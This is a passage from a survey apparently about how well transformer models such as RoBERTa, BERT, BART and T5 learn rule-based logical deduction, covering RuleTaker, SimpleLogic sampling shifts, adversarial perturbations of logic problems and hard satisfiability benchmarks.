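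In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures systematically. They trained a second network to alter RuleTaker problems so that RoBERTa would get them wrong. It could negate the statement, delete up to three sentences, or replace up to three facts with rules that still made those facts provable. A logic program computed the correct answer after each change.

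RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 99.3% on the original problems to 71.4% on problems altered by an attacking network. Random alterations caused errors only 10.4% of the time, so the network's alterations exploited real weaknesses in RoBERTa. The attacking network's success rate rose from 19.3% for proofs of length one to 47.4% for proofs of length three or more.

In one common error, which matched the results of the sentence-removal test, RoBERTa kept its answer after the attacker deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the statement but stops before checking the whole proof. RoBERTa also made errors when the statement appeared as a condition in a rule. For example, "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then ..." could lead it to answer that Dave is big, though a condition proves nothing by itself. Gaskell and colleagues think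 such shortcuts play only a minor role, because otherwise the model would be easier to fool.

Further training on a mixture of original and altered problems raised accuracy on the altered ones to 96.9%. The model can therefore learn to avoid these errors, but a newly trained attacker might find others.

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *RobustLR*, found similar trouble in models trained on related data, using problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". The models were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind but inconsistent when a rule changed slightly. For instance, if "Charlie is tall" is the only fact, the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" proves that Erin is kind. Changing the condition to "if Charlie is tall and round" makes the answer "unknown". The models had the most difficulty with negation.

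### Rulebases written by people

Clark and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on hand-written rulebases with new vocabulary. The "birds" problem is a well-known puzzle in which birds fly unless they are abnormal, as ostriches and wounded birds are. They also wrote four rulebases about electrical circuits, with 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules. Accuracies in percent were:

| Rulebase | Questions | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
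|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, first wording | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Birds, second wording | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Circuit, 5 rules | 162 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Circuit, 6 rules | 180 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 97.2 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Circuit, 11 rules | 624 | 80.8 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Circuit, 12 rules | 4,224 | 91.9 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

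The near-perfect scores on the birds problem are impressive because the problem relies on negation as failure and its vocabulary was new to the models. But the lookup model scores at least 70% on every rulebase, so the near-perfect scores should be compared with a baseline above 50%.

On the largest rulebase, the lookup model scored 91.9% and the model trained on the deepest questions scored 76.7%, so more training on inference lowered accuracy here. Nearly all the errors were on questions about a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions were not met, which means the models were now answering "true" too often.

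Clark and colleagues suspect a gap in the training data. In the rule "If a current runs through a radio then the radio is playing", the conclusion is about the radio, but the subject of the condition is the current. The models failed especially often on rules of this form, and the generator had rarely produced similar questions. The gap is probably part of the explanation, but the smaller circuit rulebases contain rules of the same form, and the models did much better on them. Clark and colleagues didn't test the idea by retraining a model with the gap filled.

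### Rules in other people's words

For a dataset called ParaRules, crowdworkers rewrote facts and rules in their own words. "Alan is blue", for instance, might become "he often feels rather blue". The program combined these sentences into about 2,000 new rulebases with 40,000 questions. The training and test sets used different rewordings.

| Depth of the question | Trained up to depth 5, no paraphrases (%) | Trained up to depth 3, plus paraphrases (%) |
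|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 90.1 |
| All | 66.6 | 98.8 |

Without paraphrases in training, the model already made errors at depth 0, where it only had to recognise a stated fact in different words. A deeper proof contains more sentences that it could misread, and one misreading can break the chain, so the drop in scores with depth is not good evidence that the model can't chain rules. The high scores after training on paraphrases support this conclusion, because the logic hadn't changed.

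Those high scores partly reflect the dataset's conventions. The labels count "Charlie has green teeth" as meaning that Charlie is green, which Clark and colleagues admit strict deduction does not justify. The model has to learn to read such sentences as the crowdworkers' task required, which is useful but different from judging entailment.

### LSTMs and the role of pretraining

To see whether the results were specific to RoBERTa, Clark and colleagues trained three other networks. One was BERT, an older pretrained transformer. ESIM is an LSTM-based model for natural language inference that also uses attention between the two texts, and it had no pretraining on large amounts of text. The third, DECOMP, matches words between the texts but ignores their order, and served as a check that the problems weren't trivially easy. Accuracies in percent were:

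| Network | Trained and tested up to depth 3 | Trained and tested up to depth 5 | Trained up to 3, tested up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| BERT | 97.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| ESIM | 84.2 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| DECOMP | 57.8 | 64.1 | 57.4 |

DECOMP's low scores rule out the simplest shortcut, matching words between the rulebase and the statement. ESIM did much better, so an LSTM-based model can learn much of the task. ESIM still trailed the transformers, but the reason is unclear because it differs from them in architecture, size and pretraining.

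The test that replaced the English with random words gives some idea of how much pretraining matters. RoBERTa scored 83.3% on it, almost the same as ESIM's 84.2% on the original English. Most of RoBERTa's lead over ESIM may therefore come from its familiarity with English, but RoBERTa kept its pretrained parameters in the random-word test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Training a transformer from random starting values on the original problems would have been a better test, but the group didn't report one.

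Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, kept RoBERTa's parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. The classifier scored 50.01% on RuleTaker, about what guessing would give. When they trained whole models instead, 19 of 21 pretrained transformers scored above 95%. Pretraining evidently helps a model learn the task quickly but doesn't by itself enable the model to do it.

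Training on RuleTaker also transfers poorly to other logic datasets. Pirozelli and colleagues fixed the parameters of a RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker and fitted new classifiers for other datasets. On LogicNLI, which covers a wider range of logic, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 36.0%, far below the 68.0% of a model trained on that dataset. On SimpleLogic, which uses only definite clauses, it rose from 61.2% to 62.9%. They conclude that the models mostly learned features of each dataset. But SimpleLogic problems average 467 words, compared with 100 in RuleTaker, so length may explain some of the failure.

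Results on a simpler task suggest that pretraining helps BERT generalize to longer problems. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) gave BERT chains of assignments such as "a = +1; b = −a; c = +b" in scrambled order and trained it to find the value of each variable. BERT learned chains of the training length with or without pretraining, but the pretrained version did much better on longer ones.

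Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols made no difference, so the benefit of pretraining did not come from familiarity with the symbols. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues noticed that pretrained BERT already had two useful patterns of attention. In one, each symbol attends to other occurrences of the same symbol, and in the other, to its neighbours. They then trained a fresh BERT to produce these patterns using only random data, and this recovered much of the benefit of pretraining.

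Rules in English require similar operations. To chain "big people are rough" with "all rough people are green", a model has to connect the two occurrences of "rough" and then move from a rule's condition to its conclusion. Pretraining may therefore help with RuleTaker partly by providing these attention patterns, though nobody has run the same experiment on that data. Familiarity with language must also matter more for RuleTaker, since RoBERTa lost 16 points when the words were replaced.

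### Why transformers did well here but not on formula pairs

The experiments of Evans and colleagues and Clark and colleagues differ in several ways, any of which might explain why one transformer scored 56.8% and the other 99%:

| Difference | Formula pairs | Rules in English | Has anyone tested its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | none | large amounts of text | partly, with random words and on chains of assignments |
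| Size | 6 to 10 narrow layers | 24 wide layers | only among pretrained models |
| Form of the logic | nested "and", "or" and "not" | short "if ... then" rules | not with the same network on both |
| Statistical features | sets of four formulas remove many | balanced answers, other features remain | yes, on similar rule problems |
| Training examples | 100,000 | 70,000 | no, but the difference favours formula pairs |

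The rules look easier, because most problems need only a few rounds of forward chaining and contain no nested brackets. This partly depends on which problems the generator produces. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that the same rule language can express very hard satisfiability problems.

But the results for LSTMs suggest that easier logic isn't the main explanation. ESIM scored 84.2% on rules up to depth 3, while the LSTM with attention that Tang and colleagues trained scored 88.7% on the easy formula pairs. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but if the rules were much easier to learn, we would expect ESIM to score clearly higher. Only the transformers' scores differ greatly between the two tasks, and the transformers also differ most in size and pretraining.

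Size probably matters less than pretraining, at least once a model is reasonably large. In the experiments of Pirozelli and colleagues, the small DistilBERT scored 86.6% on RuleTaker, while the base version of BERT scored 98.9% and the large version 99.9%. All three are far bigger than the transformers that Evans and colleagues tried, so these results don't show how well a very small pretrained model would do.

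Statistical features could also explain some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' BERT model relied on them in similar rule problems. DECOMP's poor results don't rule this out, because a network that only matches words may miss subtler features that RoBERTa can use.

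## The same problems sampled in a different way

The BERT model that Zhang and colleagues trained on facts and rules did far worse when they changed how they sampled the problems. At the greatest depth, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3%. They conclude that it had learned statistical features rather than how to reason. Not all transformers fail this way. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained one that passes nearly the same test, although it needed worked proofs as well as labelled answers.

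### Two ways to generate a problem

Zhang and colleagues call their set of possible problems SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of facts, rules (definite clauses) and a query, which is the statement to test. All the statements describe a person called Alice, using adjectives whose meanings are irrelevant. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has at least one fact and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the reasoning depth is at most six. There is no negation, so the answer is "true" exactly when the facts and rules entail the query.

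Choosing evenly among all possible problems would give a poor dataset. Large problems vastly outnumber small ones, so over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The group therefore wrote two samplers that produce problems of many sizes.

The rules-first sampler (Rule-Priority in the paper) picks the facts, rules and query at random and only then works out the answer. Suppose it picks the facts "kind" and "calm", the query "rich" and these rules:

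- If loud and kind, then rich.
- If kind, then brave.
- If kind and calm, then tired.

Forward chaining adds "brave" and "tired". Nothing establishes "loud", so the answer is "false".

The labels-first sampler (Label-Priority) first labels each statement true or false. Suppose it makes "loud" and "rich" false and the other four true. It then arranges the adjectives in levels, in this example with "kind", "calm" and "loud" at the bottom. Each adjective on a higher level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as the conclusion. "Brave" and "tired" can get the same rules as before, but "rich" is false, so its rule must be "if loud, then rich". The true adjectives on the bottom level become the facts. Finally, the sampler adds random distractor rules, rejecting any that would make a false statement provable, such as "if kind, then rich".

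The rule "If loud and kind, then rich" could still appear as a distractor. Zhang and colleagues note that either sampler can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so the two differ only in how often they produce each one.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

The group generated 80,000 problems for each depth from each sampler, and trained a separate BERT model on each set. They trained a third model on a mixture of both and tested it on problems from a modified labels-first sampler. These are the accuracies in percent by reasoning depth:

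| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | labels-first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
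| Both | both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | modified labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The labels-first model's accuracy falls to 53.0% at depth 2 on the rules-first test set and then rises, but this probably isn't a real recovery. Figures in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) show that the share of problems whose answer is "false" rises with depth in that set. A model that always answered "false" would score about 60% at depth 4, 70% at depth 5 and 76% at depth 6, slightly better than BERT did.

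Enström and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the same settings and found the same pattern, though some of the numbers changed a lot. Their rules-first model scored 50.0% on labels-first problems of depth 6. Their labels-first model scored 92.5% on rules-first problems of depth 1, much better than the original model, but still dropped to 64.5% at depth 2.

Zhang and colleagues describe the third sampler as a slight change that adds alternative proofs. Vompa and Tammet describe another change in it, which may matter more. In the original labels-first problems, the rules that connect the levels never mix true and false conditions, so a network can often judge a rule from one condition. The third sampler allows a false statement's rule to have some true conditions, as long as at least one is false. A network that had learned to check only one condition would then make mistakes. Training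 on rules-first problems should make this shortcut less likely, but a network that could tell the two kinds of problem apart might still use it on labels-first ones. Nobody has tested whether BERT did this.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The number of rules is a statistical feature because adding a rule can create new proofs but never invalidates existing ones. In the example above, adding "if tired, then loud" makes "loud" provable, and therefore "rich". In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

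Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules also predicts the answer in labels-first problems and in an even sample of all the largest problems, so the correlation doesn't depend on one way of generating problems. The average number of conditions per rule is another statistical feature. A rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one, so problems with longer rules have fewer provable statements.

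The strength of these relationships depends on the sampler, and some of them even reverse. Vompa and Tammet measured correlations with the answer "true" in their own versions of the two sets:

| Feature | Rules-first | Labels-first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Times the query appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |

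A network that answered "true" whenever the query appeared often would do fairly well on rules-first problems, but this would not help on labels-first ones. The number of rules correlates with the answer in the same direction in both sets, so relying on it might hurt transfer but can hardly be the main reason transfer fails.

To see whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced rules-first set. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half of the answers were "true". They kept the set's size and its mixture of large and small problems the same. Accuracies at depth 6, in percent, were:

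| Trained on | Rules-first test | Balanced test | Labels-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rules-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the number of rules can explain the drop. That claim is a little too strong, because the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on it, so the balanced problems are probably harder. The remaining 4.6-point difference is still good evidence that the original model used the number of rules.

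Balancing also raised accuracy on labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The gain was smaller in the replication by Enström and colleagues, from 50.0% to 57.2%. Most of the failure remained in both studies and must come from other features or a different weakness.

### The cost of balancing several features

Balancing by discarding problems throws away many of them when a feature predicts the answer well. Suppose a fraction q of the problems with a certain feature value have the less common answer. To balance them, we keep all of those and an equal number of the others, which leaves a fraction 2q. To end up with the original number of problems, we therefore have to start with 1/(2q) times as many.

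Zhang and colleagues calculated the resources needed for one combination of values in the rules-first set. "Average length" here is the average number of statements per rule or fact, counting a rule's conditions and treating each fact as one statement.

| Problems to balance | Share with answer "true" | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, average length 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
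| 15 facts, the same average length, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

In the last row, only 0.9% of the answers are "false", so balancing them requires generating 1/(2 × 0.009), or about 55.6, times as much data. These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be more lopsided. To balance the number of rules alone, the group generated ten times the data, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They estimated that balancing up to 110 rules instead of 80 would take more than a hundred times the data, and concluded that removing all statistical features is computationally infeasible.

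The calculation is correct for this method, but a much more efficient method exists for the three features in the table, which depend only on the facts and rules, not on the query. If a sampler first generates the facts and rules, then chooses a provable query half of the time and an unprovable one otherwise, the answer is independent of all three features at once. The sampler has to discard only the rulebases in which every statement is provable. *To See the Unseen* generates its queries this way. RuleTaker's questions were already balanced within each rulebase, so the number of rules could not have helped a model predict the answers there.

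This does not remove features that involve the query, such as how many rules conclude it, and selecting problems by depth afterwards could bring back some of the other correlations. Sanyal and colleagues adapted the labels-first sampler for their own data. They used negation to balance true and false answers within each rulebase and discarded rulebases with too many or too few "unknown" answers. The rapid growth in work shown in Zhang and colleagues' table comes largely from discarding finished problems, though they are right that nobody can list every statistical feature.

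### Does failing on another set mean BERT had not learned to reason?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the correct procedure is the same for both sets, so a model that has learned it would do well on both. Their argument is sound if learning to reason means learning a procedure that works throughout SimpleLogic. BERT's accuracy at depths 5 and 6 shows that it did not learn such a procedure.

But the rules-first model scored at least 99.3% on problems from the other set up to depth 2, and 96.0% at depth 3, which seems far too high for a model that only used rough statistics. It may have learned to chain a few rules and relied on statistical features when a problem needed a longer chain. Zhang and colleagues discount the shallow results because the model never reached 100%, even on problems like its training data, but a slightly unreliable version of the right procedure would also make occasional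 mistakes. The labels-first model failed more clearly, because it went wrong on problems that needed only one or two rule applications.

The group calls the overall result a paradox because the training data covered the whole problem space. Coverage here means only that every problem had some chance of appearing in training, and the chance for any particular problem was tiny. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that this kind of coverage is not enough to learn a rule exactly. One of their examples compares two binary numbers. The rules "the left number is greater" and "the left number is greater or equal" disagree only when the numbers are equal. With 20 digits each, this happens about once in a million random pairs, so half a million training examples would probably include no pair that distinguishes the rules.

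A learner that chose the wrong one would still score almost 100% on new random pairs, but it would get every pair of equal numbers wrong. BERT's results are similar, except that the labels-first sampler often produces the cases that reveal the mistake. So the paradox has a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that high accuracy on one sampler's problems is weak evidence of accuracy on problems that sampler rarely produces.

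György and colleagues argue that training should aim for correct answers on every input, because a model can do well on average and still get some inputs wrong. They also cite a result by Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started a transformer with parameters that solved a logic problem exactly and found that further training on examples of that problem could destroy the solution. The usual training objective rewards giving high probability to the right answers in the sample and doesn't require the model to keep a rule exact.

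Zhang and colleagues' results support their conclusion about the models they trained much better than their broader claim about the difficulty of learning to reason from data. Their main experiments used one size of BERT and one training recipe, though a check with T5, another pretrained transformer, gave similar results. They varied the data but not the number of layers or the kind of supervision, so the results don't show that transformers in general can't learn to solve SimpleLogic.

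### Training on proofs

Enström and colleagues tested whether training on proofs would help where training on labels had not. They first trained BART, a pretrained text-generating transformer, to write a whole proof followed by the answer. This did not solve the problem. The model trained on rules-first problems scored 84.5% on problems of that kind and 75.2% on labels-first ones, lower than BERT on both. The model trained on labels-first problems answered "false" more often as depth rose, and at depth 6 it missed nearly all the provable queries in the rules-first set.

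They then trained BART to choose only the next rule to apply. A conventional program applied the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and gave BART the updated problem. These steps repeated until BART marked the query as proved or found no more rules to apply. Every version of this system scored at least 99.8% overall on every set, and the lowest score at any depth was 99.25%.

This division of labour makes the task much easier, because BART only has to find a rule whose conditions are all among the current facts, while the program keeps track of everything derived so far. The result shows that a transformer can learn to recognise a valid step well enough to handle both samplers' problems, but not that it can carry out a chain of steps internally. Some of the remaining errors came from pretraining. Bart occasionally replaced a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless", which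 is reasonable in ordinary English but produces a different statement in SimpleLogic.

### Near-identical problems with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet returned to the original task, in which a transformer must answer directly. They first identified a problem with how earlier researchers measured the depth of unprovable queries. The usual method works backwards from the query. Suppose the only fact is "kind", the query is "brave" and the rules are "if calm, then loud", "if loud, then rich" and "if rich, then brave". Working backwards from "brave" passes through three rules before failing at "calm", but working forwards from "kind" derives nothing.

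Balancing unprovable problems by backward depth therefore leaves many in which very little follows from the facts. A network can exploit this by answering "true" when a lot follows. Vompa and Tammet instead measured depth as the number of rounds of forward chaining until the query appears or nothing new can be derived, and used equal numbers of provable and unprovable problems at each depth. This was not enough by itself, since an eight-layer transformer trained on the balanced rules-first problems scored only 56.8% on labels-first ones.

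They then made three more changes. One was to pair each training problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. In the first example in this section, replacing "if loud and kind, then rich" with "if brave and kind, then rich" makes "rich" provable without changing the number of facts, rules or conditions. Making a provable statement unprovable is harder, because random problems often contain several proofs of the same statement. The procedure removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, and usually replaces each with something that doesn't create a new proof.

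Adding the altered problems reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02, partly because the altered problems have the opposite correlation, which offsets the original one. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a network might still learn to tell altered problems from original ones and use the number of rules differently in each group. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) uses even closer pairs, in which a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula differ by a single symbol. Models trained to write out their steps on such pairs were nearly perfect on formulas from other generators, as long as the number of variables stayed in the same range as in training.

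The second change was to allow attention in both directions within the problem. The type of transformer they used normally processes each symbol using only the symbols before it, so it can't use a fact near the end when processing a rule near the start. BERT already has two-way attention, so a lack of it can't explain Zhang and colleagues' results.

The third was to train the network on two tasks together, answering directly and writing out the steps of forward chaining. The network can't use the written steps when it answers directly, so any benefit must come from training the shared parameters on both tasks. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct, for problems with up to 30 adjectives and depths up to 6. All the networks were trained on rules-first problems.

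| Training | Rules-first test | Labels-first test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| With two-way attention | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| With paired problems | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| With written steps | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| With written steps and two-way attention | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| With all three | 98.4 | 85.7 |

Paired problems alone reduced accuracy on the training sampler's own problems almost to chance. Vompa and Tammet suggest that once shortcuts are gone, a network that depends on them has nothing else to learn from. When the network also learned to write out steps, the pairs raised labels-first accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1% in a comparison over three runs. The amounts of data were equal, so the gain did not come simply from more examples.

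### More layers

Vompa and Tammet next increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, keeping all three changes. These are the accuracies in percent on labels-first problems with up to 30 adjectives:

| Layers | Depth 0–6, direct | Depth 0–6, with steps | Depth 7–12, direct | Depth 7–12, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
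| 64 | 99.9 | 100 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With 48 or more layers, direct answers were as accurate as written-out reasoning by Vompa and Tammet's criterion, which requires the two to be within one percentage point at every depth up to 6, the greatest depth in training. BERT had failed at this same transfer from rules-first to labels-first problems, so its failure was not due to a general inability of transformers. On deeper problems, writing out the steps remained better in most tests, although 128 layers brought direct answers within about five points.

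Extra layers helped only with the written steps. Without the steps, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6% on labels-first problems up to depth 6. Neither more attention heads nor longer training closed the gap. Repeating a single layer eight times did help if the layer included the usual feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector separately. This network scored 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for eight different layers of the same kind.

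The results don't contradict what Zhang and colleagues found about learning from labels alone, because the successful networks also learned from worked proofs and received more help with reading the problems. Vompa and Tammet tagged every symbol as part of a fact, a rule or the query, and marked which symbols in a rule were conditions and which was the conclusion. Like the parse given to tree networks, these tags remove a task that BERT had to learn for itself. The networks were also small and not pretrained, and the problems were short and artificial. Constructing paired problems requires a program that can already solve them, and such a program would be much harder to build for ordinary English.

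### Looking for provable statements inside the network

Vompa and Tammet also examined whether their networks derive intermediate statements on the way to an answer. A network that does forward chaining should represent whether the statements leading to the query are provable, as well as whether the query itself is.

Each layer changes the vectors, so a pattern that means "provable" in the last layer may look different in an earlier one. Vompa and Tammet found the rotation that best matches each layer's vectors to those of the last layer. They then applied the network's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" to the vector of every symbol in the problem, and compared the results with a logic solver's. They didn't train a separate classifier, so the method could not learn the logic on its own.

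For problems up to depth 6, provability became easier to read across the whole problem as the number of layers increased. Tests on the eight-layer network suggest that it uses more than one procedure. When every rule had one condition, the correct answer emerged after roughly log₂ d layers for a problem of depth d, or about three layers for depth 6. This fits a procedure that combines rules, for instance by merging "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", which can double the length of the chain it covers at each layer. When every rule had three conditions, the correct answer emerged after about d layers, which fits forward chaining.

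These measurements show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to reach its answer. Vompa and Tammet call their account of the procedures an interpretation. They also note that it doesn't explain why matching written-out reasoning on labels-first problems of depth 6 took 48 layers, when forward chaining should need only about one layer per step.

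## Tests built from hard satisfiability problems

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal tested two transformers that answered more than 97% of ordinary RuleTaker questions correctly. Both scored below 60% on problems of similar size that were chosen to be hard. The drop is another effect of sampling, but here researchers know in advance which samples will be hard. Transformers trained on hard problems did much better, though mostly on problems like those in their training data.

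### Why most random problems are easy

In 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to decide whether some situation makes every clause true. The clause "p or not q or r" is false only when p and r are false and q is true, so it rules out an eighth of all situations.

With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ situations, about a million. Each random clause removes, on average, an eighth of those that remain, so m clauses leave an average of 2²⁰ × (7/8)ᵐ:

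| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Satisfying situations, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | about 5,000 |
| 84 | 4.2 | about 14 |
| 160 | 8 | about 0.0006 |

Nearly every formula with two clauses per variable is satisfiable, while at most one in 1,800 is satisfiable with eight. A network could get almost all of these formulas right just by comparing the number of clauses with the number of variables, a cruder version of the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found in BERT. The comparison doesn't work in the middle row, where some formulas have many satisfying situations and others have none.

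As formulas grow, the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable becomes sharper and settles near 4.2 clauses per variable. Formulas around this point, often called the phase-change region, are also the hardest for solvers. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found that their solver needed the most work at a ratio of about 4.3. In the experiments that *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* summarises, effort is very low below the threshold, jumps at the threshold and soon declines above it.

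### The complexity of satisfiability and entailment

Complexity theory is mostly about how the effort to solve the worst cases of a problem grows with their size. Checking whether a given situation satisfies a formula is quick, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the formula's length. But nobody knows a method that can quickly decide, for every formula, whether such a situation exists. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

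The same uncertainty applies to propositional entailment, because entailment and satisfiability problems can be restated as each other. Definite clauses are an easy special case, since forward chaining handles them quickly.

Many theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

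That is still far from quick in the sense above. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow adds that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm also has no practical use on problems of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

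None of these results limits what a network can do with small formulas, such as those with 12 variables, whose truth tables have only 4,096 rows.

### Hard problems as rules in English

Any clause with three parts can be written as a rule. Richardson and Sabharwal word "not carrots, or steak, or apples" as the equivalent "if carrot and not steak then apples". A list of such rules is satisfiable if some choice of ingredients obeys them all. The food problems have 5 to 12 variables. A second set uses sentences like "every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" and applies each rule to several named people, so fairly short texts produce 16 to 70 variables.

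Most of the problems came from the region where about half are satisfiable, and a network had to classify each one as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To check difficulty, the researchers ran the solver Z3 and counted conflicts, the points where it had to backtrack. The problems about food averaged 3.4 conflicts and those about people 7.6, compared with 0.0 for ordinary RuleTaker problems.

They also built a hard version of RuleTaker with just five to seven variables. After training on ordinary RuleTaker data, RoBERTa scored 98.7% on the ordinary test but 59.6% on the hard one, where guessing would score 50%. T5 dropped from 97.5% to 57.7%.

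The models probably scored low because the ordinary data hardly ever require reasoning by cases. Take the rules "if the lion is red, it is rough" and "if the lion is not red, it is rough". Together they entail that the lion is rough, but forward chaining can't derive this unless we already know whether the lion is red. A network that had learned forward chaining perfectly would still fail on such problems. The low scores therefore show that the models had not learned entailment for the whole rule language, but they are weak evidence that the models had failed to learn the narrower skill that RuleTaker teaches.

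The models did well when trained on the hard problems themselves. On new food problems, T5 averaged 93.4%, with 98.0% at five variables and 88.3% at twelve, and RoBERTa averaged 89.5%. On the problems about people, T5 scored 94.7% and RoBERTa 95.2%. Those problems have more variables, but they come from rules about only five to eight categories, so a network can gain a lot by learning that each rule applies to everyone in the same way.

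The choice of training problems also mattered when the size was fixed. Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on ten-variable problems sampled in three ways and tested it on problems with five to ten variables. Accuracies in percent were:

| Training problems | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| From the easy extremes | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| From a wide range of ratios | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| From the region where half are satisfiable | 92.4 | 86.4 |

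Sampling from a wide range was little better than using only easy problems. Training near the 50% point helped even on the easy test, presumably because counting the rules works so poorly near that point that the network has to learn something else.

### More variables than in training

T5 was less successful on problems with more variables. These are its accuracies in percent on hard food problems:

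| Variables in training | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 81.0 | 70.1 | 60.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 to 12 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

The model in the last row had more training data and more varied data, so the table doesn't show which helped. It kept a good part of its accuracy at 20 and 30 variables, well beyond its training range, but was close to guessing at 50. It scored 84.9% on easy problems with 30 variables, twelve points more than on hard ones, so a test that ignored the ratio would have made it look considerably better.

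Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that the models are far from learning the underlying algorithm, but input length may account for some of the decline. At about 4.2 rules per variable, a problem with 12 variables has around 50 rules and one with 50 variables has around 210. The larger problems can exceed the 512-symbol limit on T5's pretraining inputs.

### Fragments of English

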